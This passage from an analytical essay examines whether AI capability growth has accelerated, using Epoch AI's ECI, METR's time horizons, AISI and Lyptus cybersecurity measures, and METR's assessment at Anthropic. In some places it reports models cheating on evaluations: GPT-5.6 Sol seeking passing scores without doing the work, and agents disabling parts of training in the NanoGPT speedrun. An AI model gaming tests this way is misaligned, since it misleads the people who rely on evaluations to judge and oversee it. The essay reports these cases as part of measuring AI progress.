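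To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021. It relaxed its usual entry rule, so that models from before 2023 needed scores on only three benchmarks instead of four. That gave 149 models up to December 2025, of which 17 set a new record when they came out. Epoch AI then fitted two straight lines to the 17 records, joined at a break:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

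Here t is the date and t₀ the date of the break. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 break dates and kept 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The record score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it, 1.85 times as fast. Epoch AI rounds this to a 90% acceleration.

A line with one break always fits at least as well as a straight line, so Epoch AI compared them using the AIC and the BIC, two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. The AIC favoured the broken line by 13.5 to 1 and the BIC by 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, the broken line scored better in about 90% of samples on the AIC and 80% on the BIC. These odds are probably somewhat too favourable, because the penalty counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, but searching thousands of dates gives more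 chances to find a good fit.

The size and date of the change are much less certain than its existence. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. The same method gives a smaller and later change when applied to METR's time horizons on the original tasks, with growth 40% faster from October 2024. Growing 40% faster shortens the doubling time by 29%, for example from seven months to five.

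The individual records suggest another way to describe what happened in 2024. The table shows the pace between the first and last record in each period, based on Epoch AI's scores.

| Period | First record | Last record | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | Gopher (DeepMind), 104.0 | GPT-4, 125.8 | 17 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4, 125.8 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.3 | 1.4 |
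| April 2024 to November 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.3 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | 17 |

On these numbers, the pace before the April 2024 break is slow because it averages a rapid rise with a year of near-standstill after GPT-4. The index then returned to the pace of that rapid rise, which would make April 2024 the end of a lull rather than the start of an unprecedented pace.

The early scores are too uncertain to settle this. The interval for Gopher's score runs from 82 to 110, and Epoch AI advises caution with data from before 2023. If we start three months later, with GPT-3.5 at 118.6 points, the pace up to GPT-4 is only 7 points a year, and the pace since 2024 is faster than in any earlier period. Epoch AI found that leaving out models from before 2023 did not substantially change its conclusions, but that check still includes the flat year and excludes the rapid rise before it.

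Epoch AI did not compare the broken line with a smoothly accelerating curve in this analysis, though it did in its later test of eight curves. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own work. They searched for a single date when the pace changed, but a real acceleration might be more gradual.

### The pace since the first reasoning models

Epoch AI's separate line for reasoning models has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, slightly less than the 15.5 points a year in the fit with two joined lines. One likely reason is that the level jumped when reasoning models arrived, and joined lines tend to turn such a jump into a steeper slope.

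Splitting the period at GPT-5 shows no sign of a further change in pace. Scores rose by 14.8 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6 points, released in September 2024) to GPT-5 (150.0 points), and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (162.5 points, released in June 2026).

The near-perfect match is partly luck. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 159.3 to 165.8, which would put the second pace anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year. Steady growth is the simplest reading of the index since late 2024, but the data are also consistent with a moderate speed-up or slowdown.

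### What a four-month doubling time on the ECI is worth

Forecasters often convert ECI points into doublings of the time horizon. The conversion goes back to a remark in Epoch AI's guide to the index that, when the ECI was launched, a gain of five points "appeared to roughly correspond" to one doubling of METR's horizon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam, a critic of benchmark-based forecasts, describes five points per doubling as a common rule of thumb for the 80% horizon.

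At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months, and at 14 points, it doubles every 4.3 months. The 8.3 points a year before the break correspond to a doubling time of 7.2 months. These results appear to independently confirm METR's figures of seven months over the long run and about four months more recently.

The ECI and METR doubling times are not independent, because the conversion rate of about five ECI points per doubling comes from comparing the ECI with METR's own horizons. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24.2 points and the horizon on METR's original tasks doubled 4.7 times, which is 5.2 ECI points per doubling. The ECI rose by 10.1 points a year over the same period. Dividing the points per doubling by the points per year gives a doubling time of 187 days, which is also the doubling time calculated directly from METR's horizons for these two models. The calculation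 would reproduce the doubling time of any other set of horizons in the same way.

The ECI can show, independently of METR, that progress on its own point scale became 1.85 times as fast, but the number of months per doubling comes from METR.

The number of ECI points per horizon doubling also varies. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-5's horizon is 5.9 doublings above GPT-4's, so each doubling corresponds to 4.1 points. A rise of 15 points a year then means a doubling time of 3.3 months instead of four, even though the ECI scores are the same. The number of points per doubling varies even more over shorter stretches. The next table uses the original tasks, for which Epoch AI published horizons and ECI scores side by side.

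| From | To | ECI points gained | Doublings of the 50% horizon | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | o1 | 12.3 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| o1 | GPT-5 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 4.3 |

The conversion can be wrong for individual models. The June 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores three points higher than Claude Opus 4 on the ECI, but its horizon on METR's original tasks is 39 minutes, compared with 86 minutes for Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same ECI score, but Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is twice as long.

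Claude Opus 4.6, which scores five points above GPT-5, is a harder case still. METR's main estimate puts its time horizon at about 12 hours, which is 1.7 doublings above GPT-5's. Without the publicly available tasks, the estimate is a little over seven hours, and the difference is one doubling. This pair of models could therefore support either about three points per doubling or about five.

There is no strong reason to expect index points to convert to time horizons at a fixed rate. Epoch AI warns that other quantities need not rise linearly with a linear index, and the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found means that equal multiples of human time are not equal gains in ability. The conversion is most doubtful for models beyond the range of METR's tasks, which is where forecasters most need it. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours,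 used such a conversion from Anthropic's in-house AECI to estimate the horizon of the strongest available models at 30 to 40 hours.

Even the agreement about the change of slope is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be. The ECI and METR's horizons overlap in models and subjects, and they may also share a bias from the way people build tests. METR notes that it, like most benchmark developers, mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but might manage within one or two years. If the tests of 2024 and 2025 favoured what AI developers were about to improve, both measures would show a burst of progress for the same reason. Of Epoch AI's four measures, the one built from WeirdML's unusual coding problems showed no acceleration.

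### Cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on its own set of cybersecurity tasks, which require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

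A doubling time of eight months means 2.8-fold growth a year, and one of 4.7 months means 5.9-fold. AISI describes the difference as an acceleration, but it is also a revision, since the February estimate includes newer models and AISI had even fewer models to fit in its earlier estimates. AISI doesn't say how much of the change comes from faster progress and how much from a poor first estimate.

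The later figure does not depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time before Claude Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, well below the original estimate of eight. This check can't detect errors that affect many tasks at once. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those.

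AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Under this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The limit keeps success rates low enough to measure and gives every model the same budget. But in a separate test that simulated an attack on a company network, AISI found that recent models benefit more than older ones from a larger budget. A fixed limit may therefore understate their lead and make the trend too shallow. It could also overstate progress, because a model that merely wastes fewer tokens would score higher without being able to do anything new.

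The two newest models are above the trend by an unknown amount. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so we can hardly tell from these tasks where either model begins to fail. AISI leaves open whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Even perfect measurements of them could not settle this, because they were released within a few weeks of each other and estimating a trend requires models spread over time.

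Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten professional security experts to apply METR's method to offensive cybersecurity. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Because the longer period includes the shorter one, the doubling times before and after the start of 2024 must differ by more than these two numbers do. If both numbers were simple averages up to early 2026, the horizon would have doubled about every 14 months before 2024. This estimate is rough because both numbers come from fitted trends. The start date also raises the same doubts as in METR's data.

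Lyptus put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks at about three hours, with a budget of two million tokens. METR's estimate for the same model on its broader set of tasks is 12 hours, or two doublings longer. Progress on the cyber tasks has also sped up, but their doubling time since 2024 is still longer than METR's 89 days.

For comparison, AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since o1-preview, or every 4.0 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. These figures are close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months, which is some evidence that neither set of tasks is badly unusual. But METR's suite contains many cybersecurity tasks, so the two results would agree to some extent even if progress in other kinds of software work had been much slower.

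### Office tasks, and why doubling times can mislead

The shortest doubling time among these measures comes from a field where AI systems have improved rather gradually. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to judge AI output on tasks from their own occupations. The researchers took the tasks from O*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs, and kept those that involve substantial text work. Workers rated the output of 41 models on more than 12,000 examples and reported how long each task takes a person. An output counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

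Frontier models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task models can complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, and that the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

Both figures describe the same improvement. They differ so much because success hardly depends on task length in these data. When a task takes ten times as long, the log-odds of success fall by only 0.27, which lowers a 60% success rate by six to seven percentage points. Doubling the task length lowers it by only about two points (0.08 in log-odds), so a small improvement in success rate lengthens the horizon a lot. At one doubling every 2.7 months, the length of task at which models succeed 60% of the time would have grown from an hour and a half to about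 70 hours in 15 months, while the success rate on any particular task rose by about ten points.

Success rates fall much faster with task length on METR's tasks than on the office tasks. METR's 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.5 to 0.7. Multiplying this drop by the number of times the horizon doubles per year gives the yearly gain in log-odds on a typical task. The gain is 1.5 to 1.9 at METR's doubling time of 131 days, compared with about 0.36 for the office tasks. By this measure, AI systems improved four to five times as fast on METR's tasks, even though the doubling time there is longer.

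Doubling times from two fields are comparable only if success falls about equally steeply with task length in both. Where it falls less steeply, the same improvement gives a shorter doubling time. Random errors in workers' estimates of how long tasks take make the curve look flatter than it is. Such errors may partly explain the 2.7-month figure, though Mertens and colleagues found similarly flat curves when they allowed for differences between workers, occupations and models.

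In about half of the occupational groups, the slope relating success to task length was indistinguishable from zero. A time horizon has no clear meaning in those groups. If models do as well on day-long tasks as on ten-minute ones, no task length marks the point where they start to fail, and any small improvement would lengthen the horizon without limit.

The study provides no evidence for or against acceleration. It compares frontier models from 2023 and 2024 with those from 2025 and finds that the newer ones do better by about the same amount at every task length. Two groups of models give only one rate of improvement, and seeing whether that rate has changed would require at least a third group.

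### Computer use and other fields

METR has applied its method outside software and found similar exponential trends that start from different levels. Time horizons in mathematics are about as long as in software. They are far shorter for visual computer use, where a model has to read a screen and click through programs, partly because models perceive images poorly.

Two horizons can grow equally fast even with a large gap between them. If both double every 131 days, one that is 40 to 100 times shorter lags the other by 1.9 to 2.4 years, and the two trends are parallel lines on a logarithmic chart. The gap is similar for physical tasks. In a January 2026 note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with roughly two hours for software.

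Human time also predicts success less well in some fields than on METR's own tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long computer tasks, and two annotators timed each task. Of the tasks in the hardest category for humans, 76% were also hard for agents. But so were 44% of the tasks in the easiest category, because even a short task can require an agent to read a crowded screen or react to changes on it. Agents took more steps on tasks that took humans longer, but their success was only partly related to human time.

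A trend in computer-use horizons is therefore hard to interpret. If poor perception causes most failures on both short and long tasks, a better vision system could abruptly lengthen the horizon without making agents better at sustained work. This would look like a burst of rapid doublings. Better planning on long tasks, meanwhile, might leave the measured horizon almost unchanged, because agents would still misread the screen.

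The method can fail within software too. OpenAI's benchmark SWE-Lancer attaches a payment to each task, which should roughly reflect how many hours an engineer needs. OpenAI found no correlation between the payment and a model's success rate, and METR's note doesn't explain why. Researchers can estimate a time horizon only if AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the benchmarks for which they can publish a doubling time are a selected group.

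### Pace and change of pace, measure by measure

The table lists the speed of progress on each measure separately from the evidence that this speed has increased. The rows overlap because many of the same AI models appear in most of them and several measures include programming or cybersecurity tasks.

| Measure | How fast is it? | Has it become faster? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks (TH1.1) | 50% horizon doubles every 131 days since 2023 | Probably, around 2024 |
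| ECI | 14 points a year since September 2024; very roughly a doubling every four months | Yes, compared with 2023; steady since late 2024 |
| Epoch AI's mathematics index | No doubling time | Yes, with reasoning models |
| Epoch AI's WeirdML index | No doubling time | No sign of it, but little early data |
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks | 80% horizon doubles every 4.7 months, from late 2024 to February 2026 | Probably; the earlier estimate was eight months, and two later models are above both trends |
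| Lyptus Research's cybersecurity tasks | Doubling every 5.7 months since 2024 | Yes, compared with 9.8 months since 2019 |
| Office tasks rated by workers | Doubling every 2.7 months, but failures take 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve | Not tested |
| Visual computer use | Exponential growth, from a level 40 to 100 times below software | Not tested |

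## What can be measured once models outgrow the tests?

Researchers can locate a model's time horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. Successes suggest that the horizon is longer than the tasks the model solved, and failures show where its success rate starts to drop. When a model solves nearly every task, its 50% point lies beyond the longest ones, and the estimate of how far beyond depends on a few results on those tasks.

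Scores on most benchmarks level off near the maximum. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge in which about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Every frontier model since 2024 has scored between 88% and 93% on it, so progress on MMLU seems to have stopped. A time horizon has no maximum score, but as models near the limit of METR's tasks, its confidence interval widens and the estimate can jump.

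Only five of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take people 16 hours or longer. Suppose that all five take exactly 16 hours, and that a model's 80% horizon is five times shorter than its 50% horizon, a typical ratio on METR's tasks. If the model solves three of the five and the curve passes through that 60% success rate, its 50% horizon is about 26 hours. If it solves four, the horizon is 80 hours, and if it solves all five, these tasks set no upper limit on the horizon. METR's real curve also has to fit the shorter tasks, which makes these swings smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

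When METR released TH1.1 in January 2026, it wrote that even the enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

### Three models near the ceiling

Claude Opus 4.6 came out a week later. METR's corrected estimate of its time horizon is about 12 hours. That is twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier. Lee reported in April that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact.

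METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and gives it a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Some commentators took the result as a sign of take-off, but *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* pointed out at the time that METR had warned that measurements at that level are noisy.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was difficult to measure for a different reason. In some runs it cheated, meaning that it tried to get a passing score without doing the intended work. In June 2026 METR published three estimates of the model's horizon: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The lowest counts the cheating runs as failures, and the highest counts them as successes. Other treatments, such as discarding those runs, give figures in between. METR does not consider the figures robust.

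The lowest and highest estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, as much as the rise from GPT-4o to o3. More runs of the same tasks would not close that gap, because it comes from a decision about what to count. The lowest estimate is more cautious, but it may understate the ability of a model that could have done some of the tasks without cheating.

The table shows the doubling time each reading would imply, starting from Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. That model had a horizon of 320 minutes. The period ends on 5 February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 (its release date), at the end of March for Claude Mythos Preview (when METR tested it), and at the end of June for GPT-5.6 Sol (when METR published its estimates).

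| Model and reading | 50% horizon (hours) | Doublings since Claude Opus 4.5 | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, bottom of interval | 5 | −0.1 | No growth |
| Claude Opus 4.6, main estimate | 12 | 1.2 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, top of interval | 66 | 3.6 | 20 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, bottom of interval | 8.5 | 0.7 | 189 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, main estimate | At least 16 | At least 1.6 | At most 80 |
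| Claude Mythos Preview, top of interval | 55 | 3.4 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, lowest estimate | 11.3 | 1.1 | 201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, middle estimate | 71 | 3.7 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest estimate | Over 270 | Over 5.7 | Under 39 |

Each of these calculations compares only two models, with all the weaknesses of that method. METR published the starting point of 320 minutes before its March correction, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Cutting the starting point by the full 20% would add a third of a doubling to every row. The lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would then imply a doubling time of 155 days instead of 201, while the doubling time implied by the highest estimate would hardly change.

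GPT-5.6 Sol's result alone is consistent with METR's original seven-month doubling time or with one of less than six weeks, depending on how METR counts the model's cheating. The horizons predicted by the competing trends are much closer together. If the horizon had kept doubling every 212 days after Claude Opus 4.5, it would have reached about 11 hours by the end of June 2026. It would have reached 17 hours if it had doubled every 131 days, and 29 hours if it had doubled every 89 days. To choose between these trends, METR would have to distinguish a horizon of 11 hours from one of 29, the range where it has the fewest tasks.

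The lower ends of the intervals are informative because a model has to solve long tasks to reach them. Claude Mythos Preview's lower limit of 8.5 hours makes it unlikely that progress stalled after November 2025. But it is close to the 8.1 hours that a steady 212-day doubling time would have produced by the end of March. The ceiling therefore makes a speed-up hard to confirm, though a slowdown is still fairly easy to detect.

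### METR's update of November 2026

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Their update covers public models and now supplements the time horizon with a capability index, the MCI. Appendices explain how they modelled the index and estimated task difficulty, and provide diagnostics for the time horizon.

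According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This isn't evidence that the doubling time is still shrinking, though it doesn't rule out an earlier change of pace.

METR has only estimates of how long people take on the very long tasks it added. The open-ended tasks it added require judgement, so a program cannot simply mark the answers right or wrong. In one of them, AI models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

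The results on evaluation design show why such tasks are hard to turn into a trend. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", but nobody can tell how many doublings separate those two grades, or whether the next grade is equally far away. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

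METR had already used a similar mix two months earlier. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and tested the model on five tasks, including a machine-learning optimisation contest and a set of conceptual arguments. METR wanted to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, a more direct question than how long a task the model can do. Repeating that judgement for each new model would not produce a doubling time. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text.

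### Longer tasks

The most obvious remedy is to add tasks that the best models still fail. Lee suggests tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to take a month off from their jobs to do it.

A full set of twenty such tasks, with four successful attempts at each, would cost $640,000 even if every tester succeeded. On METR's original long tasks, only about half of the attempts succeeded, and at that rate the cost would double. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, reports that benchmarks across the field grow more expensive as models improve. GPQA, a set of science questions, shocked many academics in 2024 by costing about $100,000. Without a hard enough test, Anthropic asked researchers whether Claude could fully automate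 the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no.

Lee expects that tasks of up to 160 hours would keep METR's measure useful for at least a couple more years, but that depends on the doubling time, which is disputed. Growing from a 12-hour horizon to a 160-hour one takes 3.7 doublings, or 26 months at METR's original pace of 212 days per doubling. It would take 16 months at 131 days per doubling, and only 11 months at 89 days. If progress is fast, METR might need much of that time to time humans on the new tasks.

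METR can save time by estimating the lengths instead, but any systematic error in the estimates would most affect the newest models, which are the ones people examine for a recent change of pace. It is easier to find failures on tasks from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents had a success rate of only 35% on research tasks of four to eight hours, though nobody designed those tasks to be comparable over time.

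### Higher success rates

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, disputes that models have outgrown METR's tasks. He was responding to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who worried that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph. Marcus accepts that the model solves nearly all the tasks by the 50% standard, but he calls that standard arbitrary and says the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% success, and more at 95%.

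He is right about the 80% horizon. Naam reads Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon from METR's chart as about four hours, and TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Marcus also has a practical reason for the stricter standard, because a model that fails half the time is of little use where nobody checks its work.

The extra room will not last long, however. At 131 days per doubling, the 80% horizon would grow from 4 hours to 16 in less than nine months. The few longest tasks also influence the 80% horizon, because it comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon.

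Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much the 50% and 80% time horizons can differ. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model set a record at the 50% level on METR's original tasks, with 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, so the 80% horizon alone would have shown no progress in late 2025. The ratio of the two horizons is almost 11, where four to six is normal.

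The same person would then have seen a large jump. METR's later 80% estimate for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, mentioned in the exchange with Moss, was 42 minutes. Going from 42 minutes to four hours takes 2.5 doublings. That happened in about four months, or one doubling every 50 days, which is faster than the 80 days implied by 16 hours at the 50% level. Much of that pace is due to the low starting point. Still, Marcus's preferred standard doesn't support the idea that progress looks fast only because 50% is a low bar.

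Marcus notes that there are no data for 95% or 99% success. They would be expensive to get. With a logistic curve of known steepness, how much one attempt reveals about the horizon is proportional to

p × (1 − p)

where p is the success rate near which the task lies. This is 0.25 at 50% success, 0.16 at 80%, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. To locate an 80% horizon as precisely as a 50% horizon, METR would need about 1.6 times as many independent tasks of the relevant length. It would need five times as many for 95%, and 25 times as many for 99%.

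Faulty tasks would set a limit before that. If one task in 15 has a scoring error that rejects correct solutions, the same share as the faulty questions in MMLU, even a perfect model cannot reach 95%, and METR would be measuring the quality of its tasks. Such errors hardly matter at 50%, which is one reason to prefer that threshold for tracking a trend, even though it is a poor measure of reliability.

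### Indices without a human-time scale

An index such as the ECI avoids the cost of timing people on tasks. Ho and colleagues note that easier benchmarks no longer distinguish the best models, but the ECI combines many benchmarks, so harder ones can still do so.

The ECI still needs harder benchmarks. Its formula treats a rise in score from 98% to 99% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 67%. A few grading errors near the top of a benchmark can therefore look like a substantial improvement, unless the model also has mid-range scores on other benchmarks.

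An index built from enough tests can rank models that METR's tasks cannot. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives ECI scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra holds the record in mathematics with 170 points, but Claude Fable 5.1 beats it in software engineering, 167 to 164. An index that gave more weight to software would put a different model first and could show a different recent slope.

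GPT-5.6 Sol's score also offers a rough check on METR's three estimates of its horizon. The score is 12 points above that of GPT-5, whose horizon on TH1.1 is 214 minutes. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled with every four to five points, and at that rate GPT-5.6 Sol's would be roughly 19 to 29 hours. A horizon of 270 hours would require a doubling every 1.9 points, fewer than in any of the stretches between earlier models compared in the previous section. The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours require 7.2 and 2.8 points per doubling, both within the earlier range. The index is therefore evidence against the highest estimate, but it can't be used to choose between the other two, which imply doubling times of 201 and 58 days.

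It is also unclear whether the points on an index are evenly spaced. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. Human time at least has a unit that people agree on.

### Cost and speed

METR has also tried measuring AI progress in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement on the same problem. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. The comparison includes the cost of running the AI, computing power for experiments and human labour. Because the result is an amount of improvement rather than a pass or fail, a strong model's score can keep rising after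 the point where it would have passed.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to put the human effort at roughly 16 hours per 1% speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave AI agents a budget of up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026.

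The resulting expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no improvements that survived verification. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, though he found most of them unoriginal. Here too the models tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. The agents' contribution was tiny compared with the estimated $250,000 of effort people had put into the contest.

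METR considers the human cost very uncertain. At $2,500 for each 1%, a 1.5% improvement is worth $3,750 of human work, and at twice that price it is worth $7,500. A larger obstacle is that nobody can calculate a growth rate yet. The doublings from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 can't be counted because a horizon of $0 has no logarithm, and two models with clearly positive values are too few for a trend. Later models' training data may also include newer records of the contest, which would inflate their gains over the March record.

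The expenditure horizon measures agents that work alone, whereas researchers mostly use AI as a tool. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of AI used this way. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that adapts an existing AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The Claude Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Claude Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

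This design needs no estimate of how long tasks take without AI. Counting only active human time also avoids a problem from METR's earlier studies. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. If METR used this design to compare each new model with the last, it could multiply the successive speed-ups together to build a series and see whether the speed-ups were growing.

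A single comparison between two models cannot show that. The 1.8 is the saving on one kind of work, in which a person can measure every improvement immediately, and not a growth in time horizon. The script also has a minimum running time on any given hardware, so later models would have less left to gain, and a long series on this one task would eventually reach a ceiling too.

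## Did progress speed up again after October 2025?

Progress probably sped up at Anthropic. METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The industry-wide ECI shows no comparable change, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals. The estimate relies on models that Anthropic has not released and on evidence that the company did not allow METR to publish.

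### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders can normally test only the models that a company releases, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on research inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers were at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October and together did the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

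Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on the scores Anthropic gave it. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### A ratio of two slopes

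The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's scores rose in each period and divided one pace by the other:

ratio = (AECI points per year since October 2025) / (AECI points per year before)

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, redraws METR's chart in several ways and gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. With a ratio of 1.9, the earlier pace would have been about 15 points a year.

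The ratio of two slopes doesn't depend on the scale's arbitrary units. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd reports that Anthropic had fixed its scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. A mistake like this shifts or stretches the whole scale evenly, so it changes both slopes by the same factor and doesn't affect their ratio.

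Uneven stretching does change the ratio. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark rises from 80% to 90%. The gain in capability is small if the newly solved tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, and large if they are much harder. The analyst therefore has to assume how difficulty is distributed across tasks. According to Brinsa, changing that assumption puts the ratio anywhere from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

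METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from the assumption about difficulty and from the choice of models.

METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. METR attaches no probability to this range, although the newsletter thezvi calls it a confidence interval. The judgement also draws on the interviews and the unpublished evidence, and the team did not fully agree on it. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment, METR had reason to be sceptical of a marked acceleration at the start, because research runs into diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing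 power.

The table converts the ratios into doubling times. The conversion rests on two assumptions: that the time horizon had been doubling every 131 days, METR's January figure for models since 2023, and that a point on the index always corresponds to the same fraction of a doubling. The second assumption is doubtful for the newest models, so the last column only illustrates the size of the change.

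| Estimate | Ratio | Doubling time, if it was 131 days before |
|---|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 69 days (47 to 87) |
| METR, across analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 45 to 119 days |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 | 94 days |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 not surprising) | About 66 days (44 to 101) |

### What the unreleased models add

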